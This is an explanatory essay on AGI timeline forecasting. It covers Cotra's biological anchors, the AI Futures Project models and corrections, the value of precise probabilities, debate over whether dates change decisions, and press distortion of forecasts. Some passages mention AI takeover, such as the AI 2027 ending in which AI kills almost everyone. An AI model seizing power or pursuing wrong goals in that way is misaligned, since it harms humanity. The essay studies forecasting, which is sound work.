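Alexander explains in his Astral Codex Ten review of Cotra's work that she started with her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate that a brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. The middle of the range, 10¹⁵, comes from about 10¹⁵ synapses that each fire about once a second. Cotra assumed that an AI would be ten times less efficient and would need 10¹⁶ operations a second.

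A Japanese supercomputer could already do 10¹⁷ operations a second, but training an AI takes far more computation than running it afterwards. Nobody knew how much more, so Cotra made six guesses, or anchors, and weighted them by plausibility. Three assume a neural network like those of 2020 and differ in its "horizon", roughly how long the AI must act before it learns whether it did well. The remaining 10% of the weight covers the possibility that all six are much too low, according to a summary by the research group Epoch AI.

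| Anchor | Operations needed for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, horizon of minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Neural network, horizon of hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| What a human brain computes while growing up | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| What all animals' brains computed during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| A model with as many parameters as the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |

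The fourth figure is the brain's 10¹⁵ operations a second multiplied by the roughly 10⁹ seconds of childhood and adolescence. The fifth is an estimate of total animal computation, assuming that 10²⁰ animals were alive at any moment for 10¹⁶ seconds and that each computed about as much as a tiny worm.

Cotra then asked when anyone could afford this much computing. In 2020, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, so 10³³ operations would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, far more money than existed. But she expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms to halve the amount of computing needed every two to three years. She also expected the largest training budget to reach $1 billion in 2025 and to double every two years after that.

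A simplified version of her calculation uses 2.5 years for both halving times. If x is the number of years after 2020, then from 2025 onwards

cost = $10¹⁶ × 2^(−0.8x)  and  budget = $10⁹ × 2^((x − 5)/2).

The two are equal when x is about 20, so somebody could afford the training run in about 2040, for around $170 billion. If the run needs only 10³⁰ operations, the date moves to about 2032. An anchor wrong by a factor of a thousand therefore shifts the date by only eight years, because all the trends are exponential. An error in the trends can matter just as much. If better algorithms cut the cost of training to a third every year, the original run becomes affordable in about 2030 instead of 2040.

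Cotra's model spread each anchor over a wide range and averaged the results by weight, producing a distribution with a median of 2052. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* describes a review in which David Roodman objected mainly to her "ecumenical" approach, and a commenter there discussed weighting estimates by their precision instead. Precision weighting treats the estimates as noisy measurements of one quantity and gives a narrower answer than any of them alone. Cotra's average treats the anchors as rival theories, at most one of which is right, so the result still reflects their disagreement. Her method seems better when the lowest and highest estimates differ by seventeen powers of ten.

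Cotra made *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) easy to criticise. She warned of possible errors, asked people not to share the key graphics out of context, and included a Python model and a spreadsheet that let readers try their own numbers. In 2022, Alexander used the spreadsheet to change the weights, cut the maximum budget to a tenth, assume slower economic growth and slower falls in chip prices, and make algorithms improve faster. This moved the median date only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that his changes didn't do much. But faster algorithms bring the date forward while smaller budgets push it back, so changing everything at once hid how much each change mattered.

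The important error was in the input for algorithmic progress, on which Cotra had written that she spent the least time. In 2025 John Crox showed that correcting it, along with some smaller errors, brought the date for an updated version of her model to around 2030. Publishing the model made it possible to find the mistake but did not ensure that anyone would find it quickly.

### What Karnofsky said the report claimed

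About half of Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* is quotation, because he thought people too often misdescribe what they criticise. He pointed out that Cotra had a section on what would happen if transformative AI came from a different approach. She used the same reasoning there as his argument about bounding the date, and concluded that her probabilities should, if anything, be too low.

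She also expected the model to overstate the chance of transformative AI over the first few years, because companies might have enough computing power but still lack the data, or need time for testing and regulation. By around 2075, she expected it to understate the chance, because somebody would probably have found an entirely different path. She decided it was fairest to read the results as a "rough central estimate".

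That leaves a narrower disagreement about whether 2020 methods would work with enough computing power. Yudkowsky doubted it, while Karnofsky considered a slightly modified version of the claim probably true. Karnofsky also wrote that if people expect AGI soon for reasons unrelated to biology, the report gives them no positive argument for changing their minds.

His reply is convincing about what Cotra wrote, but it also shows that her published median depends on a judgement that readers can't check as they can her anchors. She admitted that she had balanced the reasons for and against by "mentally running together a large cloud of heterogeneous considerations". She later wrote, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), that the model's median of about 2050 roughly matched her own view at the time, though her probabilities had "bounced around quite a lot".

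Karnofsky also answered the suspicion that the calculation was a long way of saying "thirty years", the figure that forecasters give in Platt's joke. He said that his own median was forty years away and that he knew several people who had used the same report to reach fifteen or less. The evidence on whether forecasts fit the joke is mixed. Matthew Barnett fitted a line to a collection of past AI forecasts, and it implied a wait of more than thirty years for a forecast made in 2020. When he left out forecasts of dates after 2100, the median wait was 25 years, much closer to thirty.

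Karnofsky then defended Moravec, whom Yudkowsky had used as a warning. From hints in Yudkowsky's essay, Karnofsky guessed that Yudkowsky's median was between 2025 and 2040. If AGI does arrive around then, Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 was extremely good compared with the usual view that AGI was nowhere close. That comparison is a fair standard, although a forecast can come close by luck. Withholding a forecast also makes it harder for others to respond, since Karnofsky had to guess Yudkowsky's median before he could argue about it.

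He was more explicit about his own probabilities for transformative AI, which he published along with the range of other people's answers that he could understand.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two thirds | one third to 90% |

These ranges make his disagreements easy to see. He finds a median of 2036 barely reasonable and a median of 2030 unreasonable. Later readers can also see where the ranges were too narrow, which they couldn't do if he had only said that AGI might come this century.

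### A model and a recorded adjustment

Cotra combined her model's results with her other considerations in her head. The AI Futures Project publishes the two separately, so readers can see how far and in which direction each member departs from the model.

In their August 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues explained that they had previously based the model on METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI systems can complete, but that it was unclear what length would correspond to an Automated Coder. They now preferred to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. If uplift minus one doubles every D months, the wait for an Automated Coder is

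D × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. These give a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, until May 2028. A sceptic can work out what would change his mind. METR had measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which it believed was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If the true figure were 1.2, the wait would be about 33 months, until May 2029.

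The full model also lets AI speed up its own development, and includes two other methods based on AI companies' revenue and on the length of tasks that AI can complete. Each author decides how much weight to give each method. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him nearly the same answer. But the authors admit that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed what they already believed, and that Lifland saw the simple method's results before he chose his inputs. Alexander had written a parody showing how easily this can happen, in which a Victorian scientist extrapolates the size of ships until they are as big as the moon, and concludes that spaceships will arrive in 2052.

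Lifland's January 2026 forecast shows how the adjustments work. He put the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the model did. He put AGI in January 2035, about a year and a half earlier than the model, because the model left out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy, both of which would speed things up. Together, these changes shortened the gap between the two milestones by about three years, whereas caution alone would have moved both dates later.

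Although forecasters can move the model's dates by eighteen months in either direction, the model is more than decoration, because Lifland gave reasons for his changes and other people can compare his figures with the model's as evidence arrives. In April 2025 the model's median for a superhuman coder, which is similar to the Automated Coder but somewhat stronger, was 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he thought the model might be mistaken or incomplete. By August 2026, he believed his adjustment had been right.

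In August he again moved the Automated Coder later to allow for unknown mistakes, though by less than before. Halstead did the same, cutting the model's probability that the Automated Coder arrives by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. For AGI, he capped the time between the two milestones at two, five or ten years in three quarters of his simulations, and set a minimum of six months in a quarter of them. These allowances for unknown mistakes all assume that the mistakes make the model's dates too early. That may be reasonable, since real projects run into obstacles that simple models leave out, but it is close to what Alexander warned about.

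Less than three months later, new evidence pointed the other way. Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's report on Anthropic implied AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They responded with several simple extrapolations, most of which put a Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid 2028. They also went back to the model and kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, which gave a median of February 2027. That date therefore comes from futures that were very unlikely under the model, and it depends heavily on METR's uncertain estimate. They published in a hurry and warned that there could be errors.

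The forecasters set out their reasoning, so critics can easily dispute METR's estimate, the trends, or the decision to trust a model whose prediction had just been wrong. Naam disputes the trends in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that data from OpenAI and Google show AI doing much shorter tasks in real work than *AI 2027* or METR's tests suggest, and that the gap is growing.

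Publishing also gives forecasters new evidence about their own views. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, measured how fast the world was moving compared with their scenario, and Kokotajlo later used the result as another way to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive. He couldn't have done this if the scenario had no dates. But stories are harder to revise than models. Lifland told AXRP that moving the events of *AI 2027* to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work, so the team mostly left the timing alone as they refined their forecasts.

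### What precise numbers are worth

Even if everyone has implicit odds, publishing them may not help if the numbers are no better than words such as "probably". Jeffrey Friedman, Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Participants had given numerical probabilities for events such as a leader losing office by a certain date. The researchers rounded these numbers to match a vaguer vocabulary and checked whether the forecasts became less accurate.

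Accuracy fell consistently, even when the researchers used the seven-step scale that they say US intelligence analysts are supposed to use. The result did not depend on extreme probabilities, short time horizons or a particular scoring method, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy.

The loss can be small. On the intelligence agencies' scale, "likely" means anything from 55% to 80%. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives some events a 60% chance and the same number of others a 78% chance. If she calls all of them "likely" and her readers take that to mean 69%, losing the distinction makes her Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and what happened, about 4% worse. The study supports using numbers instead of vague words, which applies to anyone who says that AGI is coming "soon". But it doesn't compare giving numbers with saying nothing, and most of the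 tournament's questions closed within a year.

There is little evidence about longer-range forecasts. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock et al., 2023) examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The questions were about things that rarely change, such as which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and whose borders would move. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell faster with time on subjects where specialists had no advantage even in the short run. So some people can make useful forecasts decades ahead, but only on some subjects, and nobody knows whether AGI is one of them.

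In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser looked for studies of forecasts at least ten years ahead and found that they taught very little. Many old forecasts were too vague to score, and few included probabilities. This is an argument for publishing probabilities now, even poor ones, since otherwise people in the 2040s will have the same problem. However, the lack of evidence also means nobody can yet point to a good record for this kind of forecast.

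The tournament results transfer poorly to AGI for other reasons too. Participants answered many questions, found out within months how they had done, and could adjust. They could usually look up how often similar things had happened, and the organisers had settled in advance how each question would be resolved. Forecasters of AGI have none of these advantages. On many tournament questions, forecasters also do well by expecting the status quo to continue for a few more months, because it usually does. That habit works badly for a technology that is improving quickly, and it may help explain why superforecasters gave AI so little chance of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad.

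## Whether a date changes what anyone should do

Even an accurate forecast is useful only if someone would act differently because of it. In *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated* (2022), Miles Brundage, who worked on AI policy at OpenAI, doubted that many people would. He said that timing still mattered and that he would keep doing some work on it. But he estimated that people had already spent at least dozens of working years on the question, perhaps thousands, and he thought each further year would achieve less.

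### Brundage's case against more timeline research

Brundage saw two plausible aims for early timeline research, helping people make decisions and showing that AGI was not a crazy thing to talk about. He thought the second was finished by 2022. Surveys showed that AI researchers considered AGI plausible this century, and it had been taken seriously in some government reports and in a book by Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook. Brundage didn't expect slightly more evidence of the same kind to persuade the remaining doubters, and he didn't think it had to, because governments often act without a consensus.

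He said that between 2020 and 2022, he and some colleagues were confident that AI would get much better at producing language and images, because they knew what OpenAI and others were working on. They were right, but it didn't help them prepare very much. They still had to study each system once it existed, coordinate with other organisations, and alert people who had ignored the earlier forecasts. This is good evidence about how much two-year forecasts help, since few people can have had a better one. It is weaker evidence about plans that take ten or twenty years, because a two-year forecast can't help with those.

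He also thought that most of the useful actions were the same for any reasonable date. He wanted companies to assess the risks of their systems more rigorously and share what they learn, competent people to take jobs in companies and governments, and legislators to start on serious regulation. In his view, the AI of 2022 was already alarming enough to justify all of this. He made an exception for extreme cases, because people should act differently if AGI is one year away than if it is a hundred years away.

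Brundage gave two more reasons, which he admitted were weaker. In about ten years of working on AI policy, he had seen few cases where more confidence about timing would have helped much. He also worried that the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited resources, would hurt its reputation if outsiders saw it spending too much time and money on speculation.

He then said he would change his mind if shown several historical cases of people sensibly changing their plans because of timeline research, when knowing that AGI was plausible this century would not have been reason enough. He would also accept realistic examples of different dates within a reasonable range leading to very different policies, or evidence that timeline research greatly helped other valuable work.

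### Plans that depend on the date

One commenter on *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, apparently Carl Shulman (another participant called him Carl), pointed out that some projects could use up nearly all of the movement's money. AI research and chip production could each use tens of billions of dollars a year. If a project helps only when AGI arrives within ten years, its value is proportional to the probability that it does, so doubling that probability justifies doubling the spending.

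Suppose a project would be worth $10 billion if AGI arrived within ten years and nothing otherwise. A funder should pay up to $1 billion for it if the chance of that is 10%, and up to $2 billion if the chance is 20%. If the project costs $1.5 billion, it is therefore worth funding at 20% but not at 10%. Brundage agreed that funding a favoured AI company might depend more on timing than his policy examples did, and said he would mention it as a prominent counterexample in a rewritten essay. He still thought such funding could make sense if AGI came later, and that if it was a bad idea, it would probably be for some other reason, such as speeding up competition.

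The same commenter noted that dates also matter for projects unrelated to AI. Developing a technology that takes 30 years to have its effect is less than half as important to someone whose median for AGI is 20 years away, because that person thinks AGI is at least 50% likely to arrive first. If AGI has the same chance of arriving in each year until it does, the technology has only a 35% chance of being ready first. This argument assumes that the technology is worthless once AGI exists, perhaps because AI would have invented it anyway.

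A technical safety researcher gave the most detailed reply. With five years left, the researcher would scale up the most promising existing methods despite their flaws. With ten, the researcher would look for new ideas that somebody could scale up later, and with twenty, would mentor people and clarify what the problems are. The date also affects which kind of AI to study. If AGI arrives within ten years, it will almost certainly come from deep learning, the method behind today's systems, whereas a later date would favour theoretical work that applies to many kinds of AI. The researcher guessed that a quarter to a half of people working on AI safety would find better timelines similarly useful, and added that the ratio between dates matters more than the gap, so the difference between five and ten years affects a research plan much more than the difference between twenty and twenty-five.

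Someone who advised people on careers and movement building reported saying "it all depends on AI timelines" about once a week. Policy careers take longer to have an impact than technical research, so they look worse if AGI is close.

Other commenters thought Brundage had conceded too much to timeline research. One thought it useful to distinguish a 1% chance of AGI by 2050 from a chance above 10%, but cared much less about the difference between one third and two thirds. Someone else asked about the difference between a 50% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by 2027, which is much harder to dismiss.

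This sceptical commenter also disputed the actions that Brundage considered good at any date, and guessed that most efforts to place well-meaning people in AI companies had done more harm than good. Brundage replied that he should have separated the actions he considered good at any date from those that all reasonable people would support. Still, their disagreement supports one of his points, because a better forecast would not have settled it. In *AMA*, a question session with Cotra, a questioner similarly suggested that moving everyone's median from 2050 to 2032 might hardly matter, because people choose their work mainly by how important, neglected and tractable it is and how well it suits them. But the questioner also felt that people who believed the wrong one of those dates would probably make big strategic mistakes.

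### When a forecast is worth having

The earlier choice between a quick project worth 4 units and a slow one worth 10 shows when those mistakes happen. Suppose the slow project is now worth something only if AGI takes more than fifteen years. It is then the better bet if the chance of AGI taking that long is above 40%. The table again assumes that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does.

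| Median wait | Chance AGI takes more than 15 years | Expected value of slow project | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 13% | 1.3 | Quick |
| 10 years | 35% | 3.5 | Quick |
| 15 years | 50% | 5.0 | Slow |
| 30 years | 71% | 7.1 | Slow |
| 100 years | 90% | 9.0 | Slow |

The choice changes when the median estimate for AGI is about eleven years away. Lowering her median from 100 years to 15 greatly changes someone's view of the century, but she should keep working on the slow project. If she then lowers it to 10, she should switch. Lowering it to five makes no further difference.

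The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if someone learns something first. Suppose a researcher gives AGI a 50% chance of taking more than fifteen years. She would choose the slow project, which is worth 5 units on average. Before choosing, she could read a long study that she thinks is equally likely to move her estimate to 70% or to 30%. At 70% she would stay with the slow project, worth 7 units, and at 30% she would switch to the quick one, worth 4. The average is 5.5, so reading the study is worth half a unit. Even a very good study would be worth nothing to her if it could only move her estimate to 55% or 45%, because she would choose the slow project either way.

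If she knew for certain whether AGI will take more than fifteen years, she would get 10 units half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 7. That is 2 more than she can expect without knowing, so no forecast in this example is worth more than 2 units to her.

The calculation shows that Brundage and his commenters disagree less than they seem to. He had in mind policies that would help almost whenever AGI arrives, like the quick project, and small improvements to existing forecasts. They had in mind careers and research plans whose benefits come late, and forecasts as far apart as five years and twenty. A student choosing a degree can therefore benefit greatly from a forecast that is useless to a regulator.

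### Planning with a wide distribution

Most people have to choose what to do before anyone can narrow the range of dates. In 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that they should have "broad" timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people disagree so much about when AI will transform the world that he thinks it is unreasonable to be confident that one camp is right. Many forecasters whom people place in a camp already have broad distributions.

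Ord used Kokotajlo's distribution as an example. It was for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and it peaked in 2028 but gave only a 27% chance of such AI arriving by then. Ord divided the distribution by US presidential terms, which put 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. An official who prepared only for the most likely term would ignore nearly two thirds of the probability. Ord's own distribution is broader, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three years to a hundred. It is for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

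Ord expects some government ministers to hear about this uncertainty and pick whichever date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also rejects waiting for the uncertainty to clear, because by then only crude emergency measures will be left. Ord gives a distribution and Yudkowsky refuses to name a year, but Yudkowsky's advice to expect at most two years of warning leads to the same conclusion.

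The two sides would differ on what to do next because Ord uses his probabilities to compare projects. He decided he had been wrong to think that AGI was too close for him to write another book. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He estimates that if someone's best option ignoring AI would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

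This calculation leaves out how much good a person can do in each case. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research group Forethought, calls this leverage, meaning the expected impact of a strategy if AGI arrives at a particular time. In it, the philosopher Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor compare what would happen if AI fully automated AI research in 2027, 2035 or 2045.

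Their estimates appear in a version of the note titled *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*. Both scored how well the future would go in each case if humans kept control of AI. Taylor's scores were 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. MacAskill's were 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Both thought that a 2027 arrival would make it more likely that a tiny group seized power, and that a 2045 arrival would give China more influence. Both scored 2035 highest, although Taylor called several of her inputs "illegible guesses" and MacAskill's scores are between a fifth and a third of hers.

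These scores can be combined with a forecast. Take a hypothetical researcher who could cut the risk of an AI takeover by three percentage points if automation came in 2027, when few people would be working on the problem, but by only one point if it came in 2035. On Taylor's scores, the comparison is

3 × 0.21 = 0.63  against  1 × 0.27 = 0.27.

The researcher should therefore plan for 2027 unless she thinks 2035 is more than 2.3 times as likely. With MacAskill's scores, the threshold is 1.9. To apply either threshold, she needs the ratio of the two dates' probabilities, which she can't get from a median.

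MacAskill and Taylor concluded that experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start at once should probably plan for the early dates. They thought funders should plan for a date closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before 2027. For people trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover, they tentatively suggested 2045. So even people who agree on the probabilities may have good reasons to prepare for different years.

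Some of Ord's readers still thought most people should concentrate on short timelines. One, who gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five, argued that work aimed at an early arrival remains fairly useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at a late arrival tends to be less useful if it comes early. Another complained that people research problems such as the concentration of power without asking how anyone could solve them if AGI came soon. Ord's advice on hedging depends partly on what other people are already doing, which nobody had measured. He said he wasn't sure whether people working on AI safety were putting too much weight on early dates.

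### People who changed their plans

The clearest examples of dates changing decisions involve individuals, who often explain their reasons in public. Not all of them chose well. According to *Enough about AI timelines*, by 2025 people were giving up projects that might not peak until 2029 and spending months looking for faster ones, which were usually worse. They were treating the median forecast as a deadline and ignoring anything they might achieve after it.

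Planning around only the median of a forecast can lead to the wrong choice. In a hypothetical example, a project does 1 unit of good in its first year, 2 in its second, and so on up to 5 in its fifth. A replacement would take six months to find and would then do 2.5 units a year. Someone whose median date for AGI is three years away, and who counts only what happens before then, gets 6 units for the original and 6.25 for the replacement, so she switches. But her forecast gives a 50% chance that AGI arrives later than that. If she counts all five years and multiplies each year's work by the chance that AGI hasn't arrived by the end of it, the original is worth 6.7 units and the replacement 5.6.

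Another writer, on a four-year leave from a master's degree, weighted each period by how much difference they could make in it. About 44% of the weight then fell before 2029 and only 13% after 2036. The writer concluded that a master's no longer made sense for work on AI safety and expected not to return. Brundage had asked for this sort of case, since knowing only that AGI was plausible this century would not have been a reason to stay away from the course. But other people could reasonably choose differently, and the writer wasn't advising everyone to skip a degree.

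Investors can prepare for an early date without betting everything on it. One participant in a debate about AI and interest rates reported knowing many investors who expected transformative AI soon. These investors bought AI stocks and were more attracted to cheap thirty-year mortgages. A philanthropist who had invested in AI argued that his money was needed most if AI progressed quickly, which is also when his investments would be worth the most. He could therefore prepare for fast progress without forecasting it precisely.

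It is harder to show that a date changed an institution's plans. EA Funds, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement, is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and starting a Transformative AI Fund with a full-time team. A funder would do this if it had come to expect AGI soon, but also if it had come to think AI more important than other long-term problems.

US limits on exports of advanced chips to China are a better example. According to Ord, the White House officials drafting them considered the risk of pushing China to build its own chip industry, but were focused on shorter timelines. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, China will have had little time to catch up. If it arrives in 2035, China will have had thirteen years, and the policy may have backfired. Both dates are well within the range forecasters take seriously, so this example comes close to the timing-dependent policy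 Brundage asked for. Ord gives no evidence of what the officials would have done if they had expected a later date.

### Urgency

Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he had once told effective altruists that forecasting wasn't necessarily the best use of their time, but had since changed his mind. He left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. Fortune (2024) reported that he wanted fewer constraints on his work and hoped policymakers would take his warnings more seriously if he were independent.

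He still thought many of the right policies didn't depend much on the exact date. But he now believed that most policymakers wouldn't adopt them unless the situation seemed urgent, and that somebody had to explain credibly why it was. He gave the example of COVID, which came after many warnings to prepare for pandemics. In 2022 he had thought it didn't matter much if some people remained unpersuaded, but by 2024 he thought persuading policymakers was often the main obstacle.

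His own policy advice had also come to depend on timing. He expected dozens of companies to have AI systems capable of causing catastrophes within the next few years at most. He thought this was too little time to set up entirely new institutions, so he was particularly interested in using existing legal powers and shaping how officials carried out laws already passed, such as the European Union's AI Act. Someone who expected the same systems in twenty years could have planned for a new regulator. His argument depends on when dangerous systems will become common, which could be well before AGI.

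He thought governments could see the urgency without a probability distribution for AGI. He wanted to show them measurements of what AI systems could do, extrapolations of those measurements, and analysis of what particular policies would achieve. He also warned that forecasting might become very rigorous while policy still moved slowly.

The evidence that timelines persuade people is mostly anecdotal. A commenter on his 2022 essay said that Karnofsky's posts on forecasting and Cotra's model had convinced people they knew outside the movement, who had been unconcerned about AI, more than descriptions of how AI might go wrong had. But these few acquaintances had read long explanations of where the dates came from, and a minister is more likely to hear only the year.

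## How readers and the press use a published date

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the forecasting model that had accompanied *AI 2027*. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) dated the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, and came with a website where readers could change the assumptions. In early January, several newspapers described the change as a delay to the end of the world. The Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the Daily Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left".

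The headlines conflated the arrival of very capable AI with everyone's death. The new model forecasts only what AI will be able to do, so it gives no date for the end of humanity. In *AI 2027*, AI kills almost everyone in 2030, but in only one of the two endings. Lifland told AXRP that he thinks an AI with the wrong goals would be less than 50% likely to kill all humans.

### Three mistakes about one forecast

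The AI Futures Project published a correction in January that listed three mistakes. The first was that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied that the authors were confident about 2027, although *AI 2027* stressed several times that they weren't.

Second, the Guardian, the Daily Mirror, the Washington Post and the Independent had compared the old mode, the year the authors thought most likely, with a newer figure of a different kind. This creates an apparent delay even when nobody has changed their mind. The hypothetical forecaster whose mode was 2028 and whose median was late 2030 would seem to have pushed back their AGI forecast by two years.

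Third, the same four newspapers had attributed Lifland's settings to the better-known Kokotajlo, although Lifland had labelled them as his own beside the graphs. The website opened with Lifland's settings because he was the model's first author.

These are some of the figures that readers could have confused.

| Figure | What it was | Whose |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Most likely year for AGI, April 2025 | Most contributors to *AI 2027* |
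| 2028 | Median for AGI, April 2025 | Kokotajlo |
| 2034 | New model's date for superintelligence, December 2025 | Lifland's settings |
| December 2030 | Median for AGI, January 2026 | Kokotajlo |

The seven-year delay from 2027 to 2034 comes from comparing two different milestones, two kinds of figure and two sets of opinions. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved by two or three years.

The 2034 figure wasn't a median in the usual sense either, because the website got it by setting every input to its median value and running the model once. Suppose a project has two stages, and each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking six. The median for each stage is one year, so a single run with median inputs gives a total of two years. But the chance that both stages take one year is only 36%, so the median total is seven years. The correction warned that a single run with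 median inputs and the median of many runs can give very different dates.

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* shows how a careful reporter can still mislead readers. It correctly describes 2027 as the most likely year and quotes Kokotajlo saying that the authors' timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published", but then measures the change from 2027. It reports a delay of about three years, with superintelligence now due in 2034, although the scenario had it arriving in December 2027.

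The expert in the headline is Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who had no part in the forecast. He disagrees with its dates and thinks it is hard to put any date on AI's progress. He said that AI could be the last technology humanity builds if nobody works out how to make it safe. The headline leaves out that condition and puts his warning next to the words "doom timeline".

The group had announced a real delay, but most of it came from a better model of how AI speeds up AI research, and less from new evidence about AI. Readers can't tell from a headline about a delay whether AI has slowed down or the forecasters have corrected a mistake. The title of eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) suggests that AI has slowed down. Kokotajlo had encouraged this reading by posting that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario.

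The group accepted some of the blame, admitting that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It published a table of its modes, medians and model results, made Kokotajlo's settings the default on the website, and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*.

Journalists weren't the only people who were confused. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's December post thought the change in one forecaster's median applied to both. One of Lifland's colleagues replied that his own estimate had moved by only about two years and that he and Lifland preferred different settings.

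The title *AI 2027* probably misled readers more than any missing table did. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began writing in early 2024, but it had moved later by the time they published. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* carried the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but far more people saw the title. Lifland told AXRP that the name led people to focus on the date more than the team had expected. He still thought many readers had understood the team's message that AGI could come quickly.

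### Cautious remarks in the headlines

A speaker who names no year can get the same treatment. The textbook author Stuart Russell, who usually refuses to predict when superintelligent AI will arrive, describes how this happened to him in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2015, in a session whose rules forbade attributing remarks to speakers, he said that it would probably arrive within his children's lifetime. Less than two hours later, the Daily Telegraph had published an article quoting him, with pictures of Terminator robots and a headline warning that "sociopathic" robots could overrun the human race within a generation.

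Russell's remark implied a wait of up to about eighty years, but the headline's "generation" is less than half that. The headline also described the arrival of superintelligence as a conquest. His deliberate vagueness made it easier for someone else to supply a shorter period.

Four years later, the same newspaper interviewed him about the book. In the version reprinted as Gulf News' *Will AI rule the world*, Russell says that at least half a dozen significant advances are still needed, though they could happen overnight, and that some serious researchers think only five years remain. The interviewer then comments that five years is not long to develop safeguards, though that was the shortest estimate and not Russell's own.

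When a journalist pressed Yudkowsky for an estimate, he said that the remaining time looked more like five years than fifty, and added, "Could be two years, could be 10." The title of TweakTown's resulting article, *Experts warn how AI could destroy humankind in just two years*, includes only the lower end of his range.

These are a few notorious cases, so they can't show how often the press distorts forecasts. But they suggest that refusing to give a date is weak protection against an alarming headline. Publishing a date helps a little afterwards, because the forecaster can point to what she wrote. The AI Futures Project could list which figures the newspapers had confused, whereas Russell could only tell people what he had meant.

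### What experiments show about words and numbers

Readers can also misunderstand probabilities expressed in words, as psychologists have found with climate reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments, uses a fixed vocabulary in which "very likely" means a probability above 90%. In 2009, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por published an experiment in which volunteers read sentences from its reports and said what probabilities the words conveyed. The volunteers consistently chose less extreme probabilities than the panel intended. Their answers also varied widely, partly with their existing beliefs about climate change. Printing the numerical range beside the words brought their answers closer to the intended meaning.

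Sceptics and believers are therefore likely to hear different probabilities when someone says that AGI has "a reasonable chance" of arriving soon. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's correction proposed a standard vocabulary for probabilities, but the experiment suggests that this would help only if the numbers appeared beside the words.

People can also misread a probability because they misunderstand what it refers to. In a 2005 study, Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. Forecasters mean that it rains on 30% of days like tomorrow. New York was the only city where most people chose that answer. Many of the Europeans thought it would rain for 30% of the day.

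The same problem affects forecasts about AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists several people's estimates of the chance of "doom", including 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. Axios notes that some people use the word to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control, so the figures may not be comparable. It also quotes Hinton's warning that anybody who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Readers can take that warning into account only if whoever repeats his figure includes it.

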